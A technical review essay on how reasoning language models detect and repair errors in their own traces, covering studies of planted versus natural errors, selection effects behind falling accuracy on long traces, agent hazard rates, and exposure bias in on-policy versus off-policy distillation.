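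The models had to state their confidence after every step. At their first mistake, they reported average confidence of 95% to 99.9%, about the same as after correct steps. When Theron let them continue from the mistake, they reached the right answer in 21.4% of attempts for Qwen2.5-7B, 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.6% for Mistral-7B and 3.0% for Phi-4.

Theron then changed the stated confidence or added a sentence saying the step contained an error. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer. The first column is for correct steps at similar positions.

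| Model | Correct step, 95% confidence | Wrong step, 95% confidence | Wrong step, 10% confidence | Wrong step, told of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 93.8% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

Because these models recover more often when the text expresses doubt, Theron concludes that they fail mainly because they don't detect their errors. But even when told which step was wrong, every model reached the right answer in fewer than half of its attempts, so they also have serious difficulty repairing errors. Expressing doubt can also hurt, since a stated confidence of 10% after correct steps lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 18 points.

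The difference between the first two columns probably overstates the damage from a mistake, because the correct steps came from traces that had reached the right answer and so were better-than-average starting points. Stated confidence is also only an indirect sign of what a model can detect. The R1-distilled models that silently corrected planted errors expressed no doubt in their traces.

If Qwen2.5-7B repairs 21% of its errors, the modified formula gives a 45% success rate over 100 steps at a 1% error rate, compared with 37% without repair. R1 kept about 93% of its normal accuracy on GSM8K after a planted error, and using that figure as the repair rate gives a 93% success rate. The difference is partly due to the models, but the two repair figures also come from different kinds of error.

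### Why planted errors are easier to correct

A planted error usually contradicts what the model would have written. If a model normally computes 17 × 4 as 68 and a researcher inserts 58, recalculating will expose the conflict. But if the model wrote 58 itself because it consistently gets this product wrong, recalculating will give 58 again and seem to confirm it. This may be why the small model in Luo and colleagues' example kept confirming its faulty addition.

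Some of a model's own errors are more like planted ones. A model occasionally makes an error by sampling an improbable token, and a second attempt at the same step will usually be correct. Such errors could explain why so many wrong answers changed when Iwase and colleagues had the last quarter of the trace rewritten.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared planted errors with natural ones. They fine-tuned three small models on solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They inserted wrong steps into a fifth of the solutions and followed each with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but training did not reward them for writing the error.

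The researchers then tested these models on planted errors and on natural errors made by a copy of each model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |

Recognising an error was also not enough to correct it. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. It often wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

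The planted errors were realistic. For at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors, the program that inserted errors produced the same wrong line at least once in 10,000 tries. So the models had trained on nearly all the kinds of mistake that models make naturally, but inserted at random places. Wu, Kapur and colleagues conclude that what matters is the context in which a model makes each mistake. This supports collecting states that the learner itself reaches, as DAgger does, and it helps explain why Kim and colleagues improved recovery by training on a model's own failed attempts.

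However, natural errors also occur on harder steps than planted ones. Qwen solved 92% of the multiplications after ordinary fine-tuning, so its natural errors came mostly from the few problems that were hard for it, while the planted errors were spread over all of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the source of the error and how much to the difficulty of the step.

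Phan and colleagues' results have the same weakness. On unaltered problems, the models gave a right answer after a wrong trace in at most 1.9% of all cases. Most traces were correct, so a fairer figure is the share of wrong traces that were followed by a right answer, which works out to at most about 11%. That is still far below the 41% to 78% recovery rate for planted errors in the R1-distilled models. But the planted errors were mostly in problems the models could solve, while the natural ones were in problems they had just failed.

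### What a clean test would hold fixed

Choosing failed traces creates a bias even when every problem is equally hard, because it leaves out the errors that the model repaired. Suppose a model makes two kinds of slip equally often, and repairs 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Its true repair rate is 50%, but 90% of its failed traces contain the second kind. If researchers restart the failed traces just after the slip, the model will recover only 18% of the time.

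To avoid this, researchers would have to collect errors before knowing whether the trace succeeds. They could use steps that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong on the same problem, and build four prefixes from each:

| Text before the step | Wrong step | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| From a trace where the model got the step wrong | self-made error | error replaced by the correct step |
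| From a trace where the model got the step right | the same error, planted | unaltered text |

The problem, the wrong line, its position and the number of tokens left would be the same in each case. If the model recovered less often from the self-made error than from the planted one, the cause would have to be the text before the error. If it also did worse after the replaced step than after the unaltered text, the trace would already have gone wrong before the visible mistake.

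Such a test would still have to separate exposure bias from error propagation. Researchers could do this by measuring step accuracy after each prefix, as Sinha and colleagues did with running sums.

Theron's study comes closest to this design. It used the models' own errors, problems the models could solve, and correct steps for comparison, but it did not include reasoning models or plant the same errors elsewhere. Li and Goyal tested reasoning models on problems they could certainly solve, but used irrelevant text instead of a wrong step.

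## Do longer traces cause errors, or do harder problems cause both?

If a model repairs only some of its errors, longer traces should contain more unrepaired ones. The longest traces are often the least accurate, but this may be because models write the most on the hardest problems.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models attempt 150 MATH-500 problems three times each. They sorted each model's 450 traces by length, divided them into ten equal groups, and measured accuracy in each group. The table shows six of the ten groups, from shortest to longest.

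| Model | 1st | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 88.9% | 75.6% | 71.1% | 68.9% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by more than half between the third tenth and the last. Zhai and colleagues describe Qwen3's accuracy as essentially flat, although it dropped from 100% in the second tenth to 68.9% in the ninth before recovering. Each group has only 45 traces, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance. Zhai and colleagues suggest that an unusually long trace is a sign that the problem is hard for R1, whereas Qwen3 produces long traces on most problems.

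The 8,192-token cap that Zhai and colleagues report may also explain some of the contrast. R1's longest traces averaged 4,525 words, and mathematical text often needs more than one token per word, so some of these traces may have hit the cap before reaching an answer. Qwen3's longest traces averaged 8,898 words, too many for that cap, so it apparently did not apply to them.

Harder problems require longer traces. Zhai and colleagues cut correct traces after successive steps and made the model answer immediately. R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps to get the right answer on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels, and 19.0 on the hardest. But length also predicted errors within a level. When they kept only the R1 traces no longer than the median for their level, accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 79.8% for all traces. Problems at the same level differ in difficulty, though, so harder problems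 could also explain both the longer traces and the errors within a level.

### The selection effect

Suppose a model is working on four problems and would get three right if it had to answer after 1,000 tokens. It then finishes two of those three. At 2,000 tokens, two traces are still running, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. Accuracy among the running traces has fallen from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

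Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, use an example like this to show how a selection effect can look like worsening reasoning. They split the change in accuracy between two lengths into two parts:

- **Change within traces:** the accuracy at the later length of the traces still running then, minus the accuracy of the same traces at the earlier length.
- **Selection:** the accuracy at the earlier length of the traces that will still be running later, minus the accuracy of all the traces running at the earlier length.

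In the example, the change within traces is 50% − 50% = 0, and selection accounts for 50% − 75% = −25 points.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 367 problems from the three hardest levels of MATH-500. The model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens per problem. Every 512 tokens, they copied the trace, ended the reasoning in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original trace continued.

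Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the number of traces still running fell from 270 to 151, and accuracy among running traces fell by 8.3 points. The 151 traces that kept running became 8.5 points more accurate over that interval, but selection lowered the average by 16.8 points because the traces that ended had been more accurate than those that continued. The table gives the same breakdown for all six models tested.

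| Model | Total change | Within traces | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

Wherever accuracy fell, selection more than explained the fall. This is strong evidence against reading such curves as a record of compounding error.

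Length limits can exaggerate the pattern further. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces by final length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens. Among traces that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 points. The longest groups consisted mostly of traces that had hit the limit, and the same may be true of R1's longest tenth.

A gain within traces can occur even if the model's error rate per step is rising, because a model that has to answer halfway through a calculation will often be wrong simply because it hasn't finished. The measure also leaves out traces that finish between the two lengths being compared, so it misses cases where a model abandons a right answer and stops soon afterwards.

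### Continuing after a right answer

To measure such losses directly, Zhou and colleagues found 379 traces in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a right answer by 2,048 tokens. They had the model continue four times from the first point in each trace where it had a right answer. They included traces regardless of how they originally ended, which avoids the bias of studying only failures.

Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Zhou and colleagues generated eight new traces for each of the 367 harder problems, and 100 of the 2,936 traces had a right answer early and a wrong one at the end. Ten problems accounted for 40 of those 100 traces. If every additional token carried the same risk of losing the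 answer, the losses would be spread more evenly.

They also tried to mislead the model at 90 of the points by inserting a sentence into the trace that said the model had made an error and gave a different, incorrect number as the right answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time and usually gave the inserted number. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

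The hint was easier to overcome than many of the errors planted in other recovery experiments, because it gave no argument for the wrong number and the prefix still contained the reasoning behind the right answer. But the result does show that a wrong statement in a model's own trace need not lead to further errors, and that a small model can recover when it is allowed to reason for longer.

The possible benefit from stopping earlier was also small. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a rule that knew the right answers and stopped every trace at its best checkpoint would raise accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one. That is two more correct traces for each model, out of 110 and 80 test traces respectively. None of the practical stopping rules they tested improved accuracy while saving tokens.

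These results come from mathematics problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Zhou and colleagues also ran the smallest R1 model with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, accuracy among traces still running fell by 28.6 points. Selection accounted for a drop of 36.5 points and change within traces for a gain of 7.9. But the confidence interval for that gain ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so the answers in these longer traces may have improved or worsened.

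Harder problems gave little information. In 120 traces on AIME 2024, the model reached a right answer early in only 12. It kept all 12, but with so few cases the true rate of loss could be as high as about 25%. The 379 points also cover only one kind of long trace, in which the model already has its answer and is mostly checking it. In a long proof, later steps are new work that builds on earlier ones, so errors have more opportunity to spread.

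### Longer traces on the same question

Comparing traces for the same question removes the effect of difficulty more directly. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, 2025) generated 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 300 questions from American mathematics competitions and 198 graduate-level science questions. They subtracted each question's average length and accuracy from the values for each trace, then tested whether the remaining differences were related.

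For most of the models, longer traces were less accurate, most clearly on the harder mathematics questions. Differences between problems cannot explain this, because every comparison is between traces for the same question.

A long trace may still be the result of an error rather than its cause. If a model chooses a bad approach at the start, it may spend thousands of tokens on it, try others and still fail, so the early choice causes both the length and the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues also generated most models' traces at four temperatures, and a higher temperature could make traces both longer and less accurate.

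Feng and colleagues suspected that abandoned attempts were the underlying problem. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a graph of its steps and mark those that belonged to failed attempts. The share of failed steps predicted wrong answers in all ten models, more consistently than length did. When they generated 64 traces for each problem in AIME 2025 and chose the one with the smallest share of failed steps, accuracy rose by roughly 5% to 13%. They call this causal evidence, but choosing among finished traces doesn't change any of them, and any good predictor of failure would help in the same way, even if it didn't cause the failures.

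Their second experiment did change the traces. They took 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-OSS-120B, and cut each one off at the end of its first or last failed branch. The model then continued eight times from this prefix, from the same prefix without the branch, and from the prefix with a short summary in place of the branch. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

| Model | Branch | Kept | Summarised | Deleted |
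|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | first | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | first | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting the branch helped in every case, by between 8 and 14 points. If the models could completely disregard a failed attempt, deleting it would have made no difference. For R1, a summary helped almost as much as deletion, so the harm came mostly from having the branch's full text in the prefix, and little came from knowing about the failed approach. This explanation fits GPT-OSS-120B less well, because summarising the first branch barely helped. The unedited prefix also ended with the failed branch, and some continuations may have kept pursuing it.

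### How far the two studies conflict

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows, while Zhou and colleagues conclude that continuing a trace rarely does harm. Much of the disagreement comes from which traces they edited or continued. Feng and colleagues deleted branches only from traces that ended in a wrong answer, where deletion should help even if exploring does no harm on average.

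Suppose a model picks one of two approaches at random. It solves the problem 80% of the time with the first and 20% of the time with the second, so it succeeds 50% of the time overall. Four fifths of its failed traces use the worse approach. If researchers resume the failed traces from just after the choice, the model succeeds in 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% of cases. If they delete the choice and let the model choose again, it succeeds in 50%, a gain of 18 points. In the successful traces, the same deletion would lower the success rate from 68% to 50%.

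Zhou and colleagues prove the general rule behind this example. Before a model writes a step, its chance of eventually succeeding equals its average chance after that step, with each possible step weighted by its probability. A step can therefore raise or lower the chance in a particular trace, but the average change over all traces is zero. Researchers who look only at failed traces will mostly find steps that lowered the chance.

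The same bias appears in Zhou and colleagues' data. In 12 of the 379 cases, the original trace went on to a wrong answer. New continuations from those 12 points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the other points. An experiment limited to those 12 cases would have made continuing look very harmful.

The two sets of results are largely compatible. A bad branch can do lasting damage to a particular trace, while additional reasoning does little harm on average once a small model has a right answer. The results may still conflict for large models on hard questions, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. To find out, researchers would have to delete failed branches from such models' successful and unsuccessful traces and, for comparison, delete other passages of the same length.

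Deleting a branch also doesn't show why it was harmful. The model may have copied its mistakes, stayed with a bad approach, or handled an unfamiliar prefix poorly. Only the last is exposure bias in the usual sense.

### Changing the length itself

If long traces caused many errors, training a model to write shorter ones should raise its accuracy. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, whose wrong answers tended to have longer traces than its right ones. The method fine-tuned the model on more concise traces, then used reinforcement learning to penalize whatever it wrote after first reaching the right answer.

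The average response on seven benchmarks shrank from about 8,300 tokens to 5,900, and accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. In Qwen3-32B, responses became 40% shorter and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. Most of the removed text apparently neither caused many errors nor helped much. But the penalty targeted checks that came after a right answer, so the result is weak evidence about long derivations in which every step is necessary. The training may also have changed more than length.

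Length can also cause errors without any exposure bias. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a chain of thought as a series of choices that narrow down the possible answers. In their theory, the error in choosing among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. Splitting one large choice into several smaller ones reduces the error in each, but gives the model more chances to choose wrongly.

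Suppose there are 4,096 possible answers and d is 4, so the error at each step is proportional to the square root of the number of options. The bound on total error is then proportional to these sums:

| Steps | Options at each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 12 | 2 | 17.0 |

Four steps are better than either one or twelve. The formula treats reference prefixes and model-written prefixes the same. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall with length, as R1's did on MATH-500, even in a model that handles its own text well.

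### Half-lives of long tasks

People discussing compounding error often cite evidence from agents, which can work on a single task for hours. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, times people on tasks and gives agents the same tasks. It reports each agent's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes in 50% of attempts.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fitted these results. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the half-life. If the horizon is one hour, the agent completes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. One possible reason, according to the Forethought version of the essay, is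 that a task is a series of steps, and failing at any of them could end the attempt. The model is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens.

Ord later changed his mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls as a task continues. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, in which a shape parameter describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if the parameter is 1, falls if it is lower and rises if it is higher. The value was about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people. The table compares two agents with the same one-hour horizon.

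| Task length | Success, constant hazard | Success, shape of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard could mean that agents become more reliable the further they get, which would be evidence against compounding error. It could also be a selection effect, because agents tend to fail early on the tasks they find hard, so the runs that continue are mostly on easier tasks.

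Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, a curve with an overall shape of 0.6 is compatible with any within-task shape of 0.6 or more. That range includes both a constant hazard and a steeply rising one, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

Running every task more than once provides some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant within a task, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as in one attempt at a two-hour task, because it faces the same total risk. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, the two one-hour attempts should match one attempt at a task of about 85 minutes. In general, with a shape of k within tasks, two attempts at length t match one attempt at length 2^(1/k) × t.

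Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs. In METR's first data release, all five frontier models showed signs of a rising hazard within tasks, the opposite of what the overall curves suggest. In a later release, the result depended on how the human times were obtained.

This is still weak evidence that agents become less reliable as they work. Suppose an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, depending only on whether it has the necessary knowledge. Two attempts at a task would then both succeed as often as a single attempt does, and Zhao's method would indicate an infinitely steep rise in hazard, even though nothing during the tasks made errors more likely. The method also assumes that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

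*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) came closer to this with artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances. It tested nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. A constant error rate fit success rates best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Yet average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, a decline that the good fit to whole-task success did not reveal. Error propagation could explain this decline unless the grader allowed for earlier mistakes.

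Mittal also gave the models all the steps in one message, so they had no history of their own replies. Success started lower but declined with length about as fast. A long history of their own replies was therefore probably not the main reason for the decline in these tasks.

Sometimes success falls faster than a constant hazard would predict. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3-30B completed 75.8% of short agent tasks. For tasks about four times as long, a constant hazard predicts 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but the model completed only 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents persist in their errors instead of recovering, but that alone cannot push success below 33.0%, because the formula already treats a failure in any quarter of the task as final. The steps in the longer tasks must have failed more often, perhaps because those tasks were harder. The average for the study's ten models fell only from 76.3%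 to 50.5%, a smaller drop than the formula predicts for a model that starts at 76.3%.

Even a perfect measurement of the error rate at each step of a task would not show whether a model has exposure bias. Suppose one model makes an error on 1% of steps whatever the prefix, while a second makes an error on 1% of steps after its own text but only 0.2% after a reference text. Only the second has exposure bias. But when the models work alone, both continue their own text from the second step on, so their success rates are practically the same at every length. To detect the difference, researchers would have to replace part of each model's work with a reference text and measure the error rate on the steps that follow.

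## What happens when only the training prefixes are changed?

Distillation lets researchers change only the prefixes used in training. The student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, which the teacher can compute after any prefix, regardless of its source. Researchers can therefore change the source of the prefixes while keeping the teacher, the problems and the loss the same. Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning can't isolate the prefixes this way, because the training signal also changes from reference tokens to rewards.

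### The loss and the three kinds of text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a trace, and the teacher computes its own probabilities at every position in it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation is

minimise E[D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T], with the trace y written by the student

D_t is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token t, given the question q and the prefix y_<t. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Off-policy distillation can use the same formula with traces written by the teacher.

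Comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so many developers compare only their probabilities for the token in the trace. The training signal for that token is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | q, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | q, y_<t)

The log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's replaces the advantage in GRPO, but it has a separate value for each token. Suppose the prefix ends in "17 × 4 =". If the student writes 58, to which it gave a probability of 30% and the teacher gave 0.1%, the signal is ln(0.001/0.3), or about −5.7. If it writes 68, to which it gave 60% and the teacher gave 99%, the signal is about +0.5. After the student writes 58, the teacher scores every later token with the 58 still in the prefix. If the teacher gives a high probability to rechecking the product, the student can learn to recover from the error, much as a DAgger learner does.

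The mismatch between training and test prefixes is largest when the teacher writes the training text. If the student writes all of the text before training starts, the mismatch is small at first and grows as the student changes. If the current student writes new text at every step, there is almost no mismatch. So if exposure bias were all that mattered, accuracy would be lowest with the teacher's text and highest with the current student's.

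### Results for 17 pairs of models

In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy distillation with training on a fixed set of traces. The initial student wrote one trace for each of about 14,000 mathematics problems, and training reused these traces throughout. They tested 17 pairs of teacher and student, with models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. Within each pair, both methods used the same loss and the same problems in the same order.

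For two of the pairs, Zhao and colleagues also trained on the teacher's traces. In both, the initial student's text led to higher accuracy than the teacher's, as exposure bias predicts. But the initial student's text also led to higher accuracy than the current student's in 14 of the 17 pairs, which exposure bias does not predict.

The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems for one pair, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct taught Qwen3-1.7B.

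| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 9.0% |
| Current student, up to 16,000 tokens | 26.2% |
| Current student, up to 4,000 tokens | 30.7% |
| Initial student, up to 4,000 tokens | 39.8% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 47.5% |

Zhao and colleagues took both figures for the current student from another paper. In their own runs, which limited both methods to 4,000 tokens, training on the initial student's text scored 9.5 points higher at the last step than training on the current student's. The longer limit therefore seems to account for about a third of the 13.6-point gap between 26.2% and 39.8%.

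The advantage was also small in four of the 14 pairs, averaging below one point over the training run. The other ten all had Qwen3 students.

Zhao and colleagues found that the advantage depended on how similar the student and teacher were at the start. They measured similarity by overlap, the share of the student's 64 most probable next tokens that were also among the teacher's top 64. The advantage of the initial student's text tended to be lower when overlap was higher (correlation −0.73). The table gives examples, with the advantage in percentage points averaged over training.

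| Student | Teacher | Overlap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 56.9% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 58.9% | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 79.7% | −1.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −0.7 |

The correlation comes mostly from a difference between two groups of pairs. In nine pairs, all with Qwen3 students, overlap was between 57% and 64%, and the advantage ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 points. Within this group, the advantage had almost no relation to overlap. In the other eight pairs, overlap was at least 69% and the advantage never exceeded 1.4 points. Low overlap may therefore be a proxy for some other property of the Qwen3 pairs.

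The loss may also have favoured some kinds of text. A loss estimated from a single token is correct on average only if the current student chose that token, so using text from another model can bias the estimate as well as change the prefix. Zhao and colleagues checked this with a loss that compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for many tokens at each position. Training on the initial student's text still worked better than training on the current student's.

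### Longer traces and repeated self-correction

The current student's text got worse during training in many of these pairs. Zhao and colleagues tracked its length in 16 pairs, and in 15 of them it was 7% to 113% longer by the end than the initial student's text. In some pairs, it was longer than the teacher's traces.

One training problem asks for the hundreds digit of 1 + 12 + 123 + … + 123456789, which is 2. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found this in 5,688 tokens. After 201 steps of on-policy distillation, it reached 2, switched to 3, switched several more times and hit the limit of 16,384 tokens without answering. On another problem, a 7-billion-parameter student found the right answer both before and after training, but its trace grew from 2,228 to 9,016 tokens. Words such as "wait" and "but" appeared 10 times in the first trace and 117 times in the second, though they are only a rough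 sign of self-correction, since "but" has many other uses.

One possible mechanism is that the teacher gives "wait" a high probability after a doubtful line, and the student learns to write "wait" much more easily than it learns to correct the error, so it interrupts itself more often without fixing more errors. These interruptions appear in the next round of training text, where they can prompt more. Text from the initial student cannot drift this way because that text never changes.

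Two further results suggest that the new text caused the decline. First, Zhao and colleagues took students that had trained on the initial student's text and switched them to on-policy distillation. In pairs with low overlap, accuracy fell to the level that on-policy distillation reaches from scratch, so a better starting point did not prevent the decline. In a pair with 86.8% overlap, switching raised accuracy. Second, the current student's text had its largest average advantage in R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B, the only pair whose traces became shorter.

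Zhao and colleagues trained on only the first quarter of each trace from the initial student, with four times as many traces to keep the number of tokens equal. Accuracy rose more slowly and ended lower than with full traces, so cutting off the later part of each trace is not a good solution. The teacher's signal on later steps is therefore useful, at least in text that has not yet deteriorated.

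Updating the text still helps when the student starts out weak. A base model that had not learned to follow instructions reached higher accuracy with the current student's text than with the initial student's, probably because the initial traces were too poor to learn much from.

### Reversed exposure bias

Zhao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that training text has to resemble what both the student and the teacher would write. In their account, text unlike the student's causes exposure bias, and the teacher's probabilities are unreliable on text unlike its own. *Backtracking When It Strays* calls this second problem "reversed exposure bias". The teacher has to predict from prefixes it would not have written, and its predictions get worse as the student's text departs from its own.

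*O²PD* (2026) tested whether a teacher model can continue a student model's partial solution. On MATH-500, the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 73.8% of problems and the teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part of the solution got longer. But accuracy would have to fall from 85.8% to 73.8% even if the teacher handled the student's text perfectly, because when the student writes the whole solution, the answer is the student's.

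*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separated correct from incorrect student traces and found that the teacher's accuracy on the incorrect traces dropped sharply with length. This result has the same weakness, because a teacher that takes over at the end of a wrong trace has little chance to correct it. The teacher may fail because the prefix is wrong, not because another model wrote it.

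The recovery experiments by Silver and colleagues separate these causes better. When another model wrote the opening, QwQ-32B-Preview performed much worse, but DeepSeek-R1 was hardly affected. Reversed exposure bias is therefore plausible, but its size probably depends on which model is the teacher.

*Backtracking When It Strays* presents two measurements as direct evidence, from its fine-tuned Qwen3-4B student and the two larger teachers. For each model, the paper compared next-token probabilities after the student's text with those after the teacher's text at the same length. The KL divergence between the two distributions grew with length for the teacher as well as the student.

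Two texts can diverge in this way and both be correct. For example, one correct solution to 17 × 24 starts with 17 × 20, and another starts with 10 × 24. After ten tokens, the two texts are at different points in different calculations, so any good model will predict different next tokens for them. The longer two correct solutions run, the less they need to have in common. To show that the teacher's predictions get worse, researchers would have to check whether the steps it predicts are correct.

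The paper also reports that the student gave the tokens in its own traces higher probabilities than the teacher did. This is true by definition, because when a model samples text from its own probabilities, no other model can give that text a higher log probability on average. The average of A_t over the student's own tokens is therefore zero or negative even when the teacher's advice is perfect.

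The growth with length also depends on what is measured. *O²PD* compared the student's and teacher's probabilities on the same student-written text and found the largest mismatch near the beginning, both before and after training.

*Backtracking When It Strays* also argues mathematically that after a badly flawed prefix, the teacher's probabilities become nearly uniform, so they give the student almost no useful signal. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a much milder effect on one fixed set of student-written prefixes. The teacher's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 2.86 nats, which was higher than on coherent text but far below the 11.5 nats of a uniform choice among 100,000 tokens. The student could still learn from the teacher on these prefixes, where its loss fell from 0.789 to 0.057.

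Zhao and colleagues compared the teacher's certainty on text from the initial and current students in eight pairs of reasoning models. In seven, the teacher was more certain on the current student's text. Repetition could explain this, because once a text starts repeating itself, both models can predict that it will continue. The teacher's signal would then be weak because its predictions match the student's, not because they have become random.

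Changing the teacher would test the idea better. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) proposes using RLVR to train the teacher to finish solutions from the student's prefixes, then running on-policy distillation with the usual loss. If students learn more from the adapted teacher, the original teacher's unfamiliarity with their prefixes was probably part of the problem, unless the extra training simply made the teacher better at mathematics.

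*Backtracking When It Strays* tries to avoid both biases by editing the traces:

1. The student writes a solution while the teacher checks how probable each step is.
2. When a step falls below a threshold, the method goes back to the last safe point before the probability dropped most sharply.
3. The teacher writes the rest of the solution from there, without seeing the flawed steps.
4. The training trace keeps the student's flawed steps, followed by a word such as "However" and the teacher's continuation.

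The paper reports an average gain of about 3%. Leaving the flawed steps out of the training traces lowered accuracy by about two points on each of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, which on each AIME test is 5 attempts out of 240. With a smaller student, the full method and ordinary on-policy distillation differed by at most 1.3 points in average accuracy. If reversed exposure bias were severe, a method that removes it should have had a clearer advantage.

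### How much of the gain comes from the prefixes

In the best-controlled comparisons of models at full precision, training on the student's text instead of the teacher's adds at most a few points to a much larger gain from distillation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) independently varied who wrote the text (teacher or student), the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL gives the most weight to tokens the teacher would write, and reverse KL to those the student would write. Developers usually pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's, so many comparisons change both at once.

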